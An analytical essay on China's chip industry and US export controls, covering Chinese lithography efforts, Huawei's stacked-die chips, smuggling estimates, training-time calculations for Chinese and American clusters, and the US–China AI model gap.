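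The rivalry continued after the crackdown. In March 2026, Wang and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends #24* (2025) gives a more favorable account of the system, describing a mix of central direction and decentralised competition that it compares to a steamroller. Both descriptions can be accurate, because competition has worked well in etching and deposition, where several companies can sell similar machines, but lithography needs thousands of suppliers to work on one machine.

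### Older chips and the 2023 essay

Huang thought Chinese industrial policy had worked relatively well for older generations of chips, such as the sensors, power switches and controllers in an electric car. Carmakers develop these parts closely with their suppliers, and labour in China is cheap, so the policy works with market forces, whereas he argued that it has to work against them for leading-edge chips.

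In their Foreign Affairs essay, Huang and Drexel described a contest over both advanced and older chips. They wrote that Huawei's 2023 phone processor suggested China was gaining ground on advanced chips faster than expected, but they doubted that it could make the processor at a competitive cost and did not expect it to perfect EUV for some time. They also warned that if China dominated older chips, it could cut off parts for American energy infrastructure or spy through smart devices. In 2022 Chinese companies already had more than three-quarters of the world market for the chips that connect such devices.

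They proposed a different response for each:

- For advanced chips, the United States should keep tightening its controls and extend them to the components China needs for its own lithography machines, including EUV. It should also develop mechanisms inside chips that block prohibited uses, so that American companies could sell advanced chips to China for legitimate ones.
- For older chips, they rejected broad controls because the market is too complex and has no clear chokepoints. The United States should make sure it has other suppliers, for instance in India and Mexico, and check foreign components for backdoors.
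- In chip design, a third area where they saw China gaining, it should invest in its own research and software.

The essay's argument is weakest where it separates advanced chips from older ones. Factories that make older chips are the customers of Chinese equipment makers, and the essay notes that these factories use more and more Chinese equipment. The factories can also import DUV machines that SMIC's advanced lines cannot. A policy that leaves older chips alone therefore helps China build up what it needs for advanced ones. The Chinese analyst He Pengyu makes a related argument in Sinification's *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.*, calling the expansion in older chips a "game-changer" that could give China strategic autonomy.

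### Chinese lithography machines

Huang and Drexel also saw a Chinese lithography machine due to launch in 2023 as a sign that China was becoming less dependent on foreign equipment. The machine was probably the SSA/800 from the state-owned company SMEE, and no factory has ever used it.

Another Chinese machine is further along. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company, was making immersion machines. "Mass production" is an overstatement, since the company plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. The first ones are for SMIC and two other chipmakers to test, not for volume output. The Financial Times compared an earlier version, which SMIC has been testing since 2025, to a machine that ASML launched in 2008. Nobody has published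 the new machine's speed or how accurately it aligns one exposure with the next.

Huang's point about suppliers applies even to this older technology. Delays in parts from Japan have limited production to five machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the projection lenses come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Huang and Drexel were therefore right to advise controlling components, but the lenses reached China anyway.

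Reuters found that former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and, according to two of Reuters' sources, used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The team's biggest difficulty was getting optics as good as those from Zeiss.

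The light sources that other Chinese groups have built are also much weaker than ASML's. The last column below assumes that 2% of the light gets through, as it would with ASML's mirrors.

| Light source | Power at the source | Power at the wafer |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, in production | about 600 W | 12 W |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W | 2 W |
| Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up | 15 W | 0.3 W |

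Langdao Silex showed its prototype in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports the light source's power. With a fortieth of the light, each exposure would take about 40 times as long. InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026) reports the company's claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away.

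The government wants working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. This fits Huang's view that China would probably be able to make EUV machines in 2030 or beyond. A few working chips would still be a long way from volume production. China knows that EUV works and can study ASML's machines, so it should be faster than ASML was. If it took half as long as ASML to get from a prototype to commercial chips, it would have them in about 2034.

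### Ways around EUV

Huang was least certain about whether China would need EUV at all. In the late 1990s, he said, the chip industry had several candidates for its next lithography technology, including X-rays, ion beams, electron beams and EUV. It chose EUV based on the information it had then, and the investment that followed left the alternatives far behind. Through this kind of path dependence, a technology can win without being the best one available. China cannot buy EUV machines, so it has more reason than other countries to try the alternatives.

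The argument shows that other routes may exist, but not that they would be cheaper. A country that chooses an abandoned technology has to develop it alone, without experienced engineers to hire or used machines to take apart. This may be why China's best-known project is a copy of EUV.

SMIC's newer processes still rely on DUV. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) puts N+3 in the 7-nanometre class and reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip found the process much less efficient than foreign ones.

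Huawei's LogicFolding is closer to what Huang had in mind. It stacks dies so that signals travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across the chip. According to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026), Huawei unveiled the first chip of this kind, a mass-produced phone processor called the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. Li's *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (2026) reports Huawei's claims that the design raises transistor density by 55% on the same process node and cuts the AI processor's power use by 66%.

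Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million, must count the transistors on both of the chip's dies over the area of one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives each die an area of 120.65 square millimetres, about the same as the single die of an earlier model, so the new chip uses almost twice as much silicon. Per square millimetre of silicon, its density is 238 ÷ 2 = 119 million, or 23% less than before. LogicFolding saves power but uses more wafers, and China is short of advanced wafers.

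The chip also does not yet stack much logic on logic. Its lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. AMD has sold processors with cache stacked on logic since 2022. The stacked Ascend planned for 2030 will also have to handle more heat, because AI chips run much hotter than phone chips.

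Other alternatives are at an earlier stage. One Chinese start-up wants to make 5-nanometre-class chips without EUV by 2029, using materials only a few atoms thick, according to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026). Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator, which would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around.

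## What the chip shortage means for training frontier models

Huang used his figures for wafers and machines to assess which AI models Chinese companies could train. In July 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that they had enough computing power to train models about as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Whether they could reach the level of a GPT-5 or GPT-6 was an open question. People in the West were talking about clusters costing $10 billion or even $100 billion. China could not buy the newest chips for such clusters, and Huang did not think it could make enough of its own.

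Huang put China 1.5 to 2 years behind, counting from the middle or end of 2022, when he thought OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Counting from GPT-4's release, the gap is about 16 months. He also said that Chinese companies were not closing the gap very fast.

Most of the chips behind this progress came from Nvidia. In mid-2023, engineers in Beijing told Huang that they were combining old and new Nvidia processors with Huawei chips and gaming graphics cards, in systems that crashed every few days. A year later, several laboratories had enough chips for training runs close to GPT-4's. They used A100s bought before the controls, the reduced-performance chips that Nvidia designed for China, some domestic chips and some smuggled ones.

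Huang guessed that smugglers had brought in tens of thousands of A100s and H100s, worth close to a billion dollars, but he warned that the error bars were "pretty big". The two numbers are at least consistent, since a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each. The direct evidence was weaker, because the reports he mentioned were of hundreds of chips at a time, and it would take around a hundred such shipments to reach his total.

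### Heim and Huang on DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well against the best American ones. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on only 2,000 H800s, and some commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Heim and Huang replied that it was too early to tell. Controls stop new purchases but leave companies with the chips they already have. China was still running older data centres with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building new ones with hundreds of thousands. The shortage would therefore start to hold Chinese companies back when they had to replace or expand their data centres.

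Heim and Huang also argued that better methods help both sides. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result. A company with 2,000 chips can now do what used to take 4,000, which they call the access effect. A company with 200,000 chips can do what used to take 400,000 and may train a model that nobody could before, which they call the performance effect. The second company still has a hundred times as much computing power as the first.

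This assumes that both companies learn the method. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail while American companies mostly keep theirs secret, so the Americans can copy DeepSeek more easily than DeepSeek can copy them.

In their essay, Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that it takes twice the computing power to get the same results, and twice as much again because of less efficient use of data. They say DeepSeek's leaders were acknowledging a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but Liang is describing weaker methods, which raise the need for chips, rather than the number of chips DeepSeek has. His next remark, that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips", supports them better.

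In the essay, Heim and Huang also moved the argument away from the largest training runs, writing that controls can affect a whole industry more easily than they can stop any single run. AI companies use 60 to 80% of their computing power for deployment, so a shortage means fewer users, higher costs and less revenue. It also means less training data, because companies increasingly have existing models write it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

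That is why the two authors worried about the H20. Its slight advantage over the H100 disappears as the number of users grows, though. With a 70-gigabyte model, the chip reads the parameters once for each fragment of text, however many users it is serving, but does about 140 billion operations for every user. Whichever takes longer sets the pace:

| Users at the same time | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
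| 1 | 17.5 ms | 21 ms |
| 44 | 21 ms | 21 ms |
| 200 | 95 ms | 21 ms |

The H20 is therefore the better chip for small groups of users but much worse for large ones. Long documents improve its relative performance, because the chip also has to read the stored text of each user's conversation.

### How much computing one model takes

The time a training run takes depends on four numbers:

Time = operations ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

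Utilisation is the share of a chip's nominal speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data or for each other. Huang compared China's best chips to the A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 A100s perform 1.09 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and complete 10²⁶ operations in about 106 days. Huawei probably made 15 times as many accelerators as that in 2026.

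That would have been enough for most of the models that Anthropic, a leading American company, released in 2026. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

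Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, thinks Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions that used more compute. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027.

The best-studied Chinese site for such a run is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimate that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12% of Colossus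 2.

At 35% utilisation, the training times would be:

| Cluster | 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H800s (DeepSeek V3) | 4.6 years | 14 years | 69 years |
| 100,000 A100s | 106 days | 318 days | 4.4 years |
| Horinger | 41 days | 124 days | 1.7 years |
| Colossus 2 | 3 days | 9 days | 44 days |

The training times for Horinger are optimistic. Its chips are spread over several buildings, and the largest working building has the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, which alone would need 84 days for 10²⁶ operations. Ascends may also run at lower utilisation than Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company might also need more operations than Anthropic to train an equally good model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. If Liang's factor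 of four still applied, the 41 days would become 165.

Even so, China has enough domestic chips for one training run the size of those used for most 2026 Claude models. The shortage matters more for the next size up, which would take six weeks at Colossus 2 and most of two years at Horinger.

Huang's claim about the very largest clusters has held up well measured by computing power. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Together they would equal roughly 900,000 H100s, about four-fifths of Colossus 2. The claim looks weaker measured by cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of the site at $6.4 billion so far and $13.3 billion by early 2028, so China will probably have a $10 billion cluster of domestic chips within two years, though it will be equivalent to only 141,000 H100s.

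### What else the chips are for

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 80 million hours of H100 time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $160 million, or 0.4% of the annual total, so ten such runs a year would use 4%.

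The rest goes to deployment, generating data and experiments, many of which fail. Published training figures usually leave out the experiments, which makes them easy to overlook. Heim and Huang made this point about DeepSeek, whose reported cost covered only the final run. They suspected that the company had needed many chips to learn how to train a model with fewer, since it had earlier run a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had 50,000 H800s.

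Huang gave 80,000 Hours an example of how a chip shortage affects experiments. Before OpenAI released its video generator Sora, a group from Tsinghua University had published an architecture much like Sora's. When people asked why the group had not built Sora first, the answer was that it had started with images because they took less computing power. It also lacked OpenAI's data and infrastructure. In this kind of shortage, companies don't attempt the training run, so there is no failed run to observe.

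This disadvantage may grow as AI systems take over more of the research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it will increasingly work like an advantage in staff, since more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. The chip gap may matter somewhat less if McCandlish is right that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, and that AI systems may speed up that progress even if training runs do not grow much. But running those AI systems also takes chips.

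### Training and deployment on Chinese chips

By late 2026 there was good evidence that Chinese chips work for deployment. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascends, and said the code was already handling large-scale user traffic. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), the typical wait for the first word on the Ascend 950DT was 277 milliseconds, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens (word fragments). Each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

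The 950DT has memory as fast as the H20's and does arithmetic more than three times as fast. The H20 therefore matters less than it did when Heim and Huang wrote about it, where China can get the 950DT. But Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026 because it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

The evidence on training is weaker. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, point out that Huawei has its own Pangu models but no frontier laboratory to prove that its chips can train leading ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats as an open technical question. If each chip were as fast as a 910B, the cluster would be powerful enough for this, performing about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 35% utilisation.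 But the number of parameters does not show how good the model is or how many attempts it took.

Unfamiliar chips are harder to use for training than for deployment, because training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, while a fault during deployment briefly affects a few users. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and buggy. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and will accept higher costs on Chinese ones when they have no choice.

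Deploying models on Ascends still helps training indirectly. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports analysts' view that this frees Nvidia chips for developing models. A company that uses 60 to 80% of its Nvidia chips for deployment would have 2.5 to 5 times as many left for everything else if it moved all of that work to Ascends.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months and the advantage in computing power at roughly seven to one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a lag of that length means Chinese companies have passed its level. That answers half of Huang's open question, and the gap has closed faster than he expected. The true gap is probably somewhat longer because, as Heim and Huang noted, American companies keep their best models private for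 a time.

A sevenfold shortage of computing power can go together with a lag of only months. Assume that a model's ability depends on effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods), and that both sides use the same methods. Then:

Lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective computing power)

If effective computing power grows threefold a year, a company with a seventh as much as its rival is 21 months behind. If it grows tenfold, the lag is only 10 months. Faster progress in methods therefore shortens the delay without changing the ratio. These growth rates are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out what companies learn from each other's models.

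The narrower gap is also poor evidence about Chinese chips. The commentator Michael Parekh lists three American sources of China's progress: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). The rented chips alone are equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. That is more than Huawei's output for the year. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against all three sources, and by Parekh's account the American lead is growing from between three and six months to nine months. If Heim and Huang were right about the delay, the lead should grow further as China loses access to these sources.

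Huang also described how China could take the lead despite the shortage. In his scenario, GPT-5 disappoints and American investors lose interest, while Chinese companies keep earning money by building AI into the ordinary economy and spend it on other approaches, perhaps ones that need less computing power. China has a tradition of research on brain-inspired computing, and companies that cannot win by scale have more reason to explore. Huang called this path narrow and would not have bet on it. American investment has continued so far. By Josh You's figures, Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

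### Whether the controls backfire

Critics of the controls claim that scarcity has forced Chinese companies to become more efficient. Heim and Huang answered this fairly well by pointing out that training has always become cheaper over time and that DeepSeek developed its methods with a good supply of Nvidia chips. Scarcity may have sped up the work, but American companies, which face no embargo, also save a great deal of money by training efficiently, as Anthropic apparently does.

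The other claim is that the controls create a protected market for Huawei. The essay on DeepSeek hardly deals with this, and the later evidence for it is stronger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Bernstein analysts expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Shan and Patel think that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek's engineers are now fixing the bad software that Epoch AI gave as a reason to avoid Chinese chips. They would have had much less reason to do so if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

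But the controls are only part of the cause. China began its campaign to replace foreign chips in 2015, well before the controls, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government has told companies to keep their Nvidia hardware for operations abroad. Lifting the controls therefore might not bring those customers back. Extra demand also can't raise Huawei's output much at the moment, because Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make. The protected market helps Huawei improve its software and finance its next factories, which will matter more once it has enough wafers and memory.

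But the controls deny China computing power in the meantime. McGuire calculated that three million H200s, exported in 2026, would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Supporters and critics of the controls therefore disagree mostly about timing. The missing chips matter more than Huawei's better software if the next few years decide who leads in AI, but the critics have a much better case if the contest lasts into the 2030s, when Huang thought China might have its own advanced machines.
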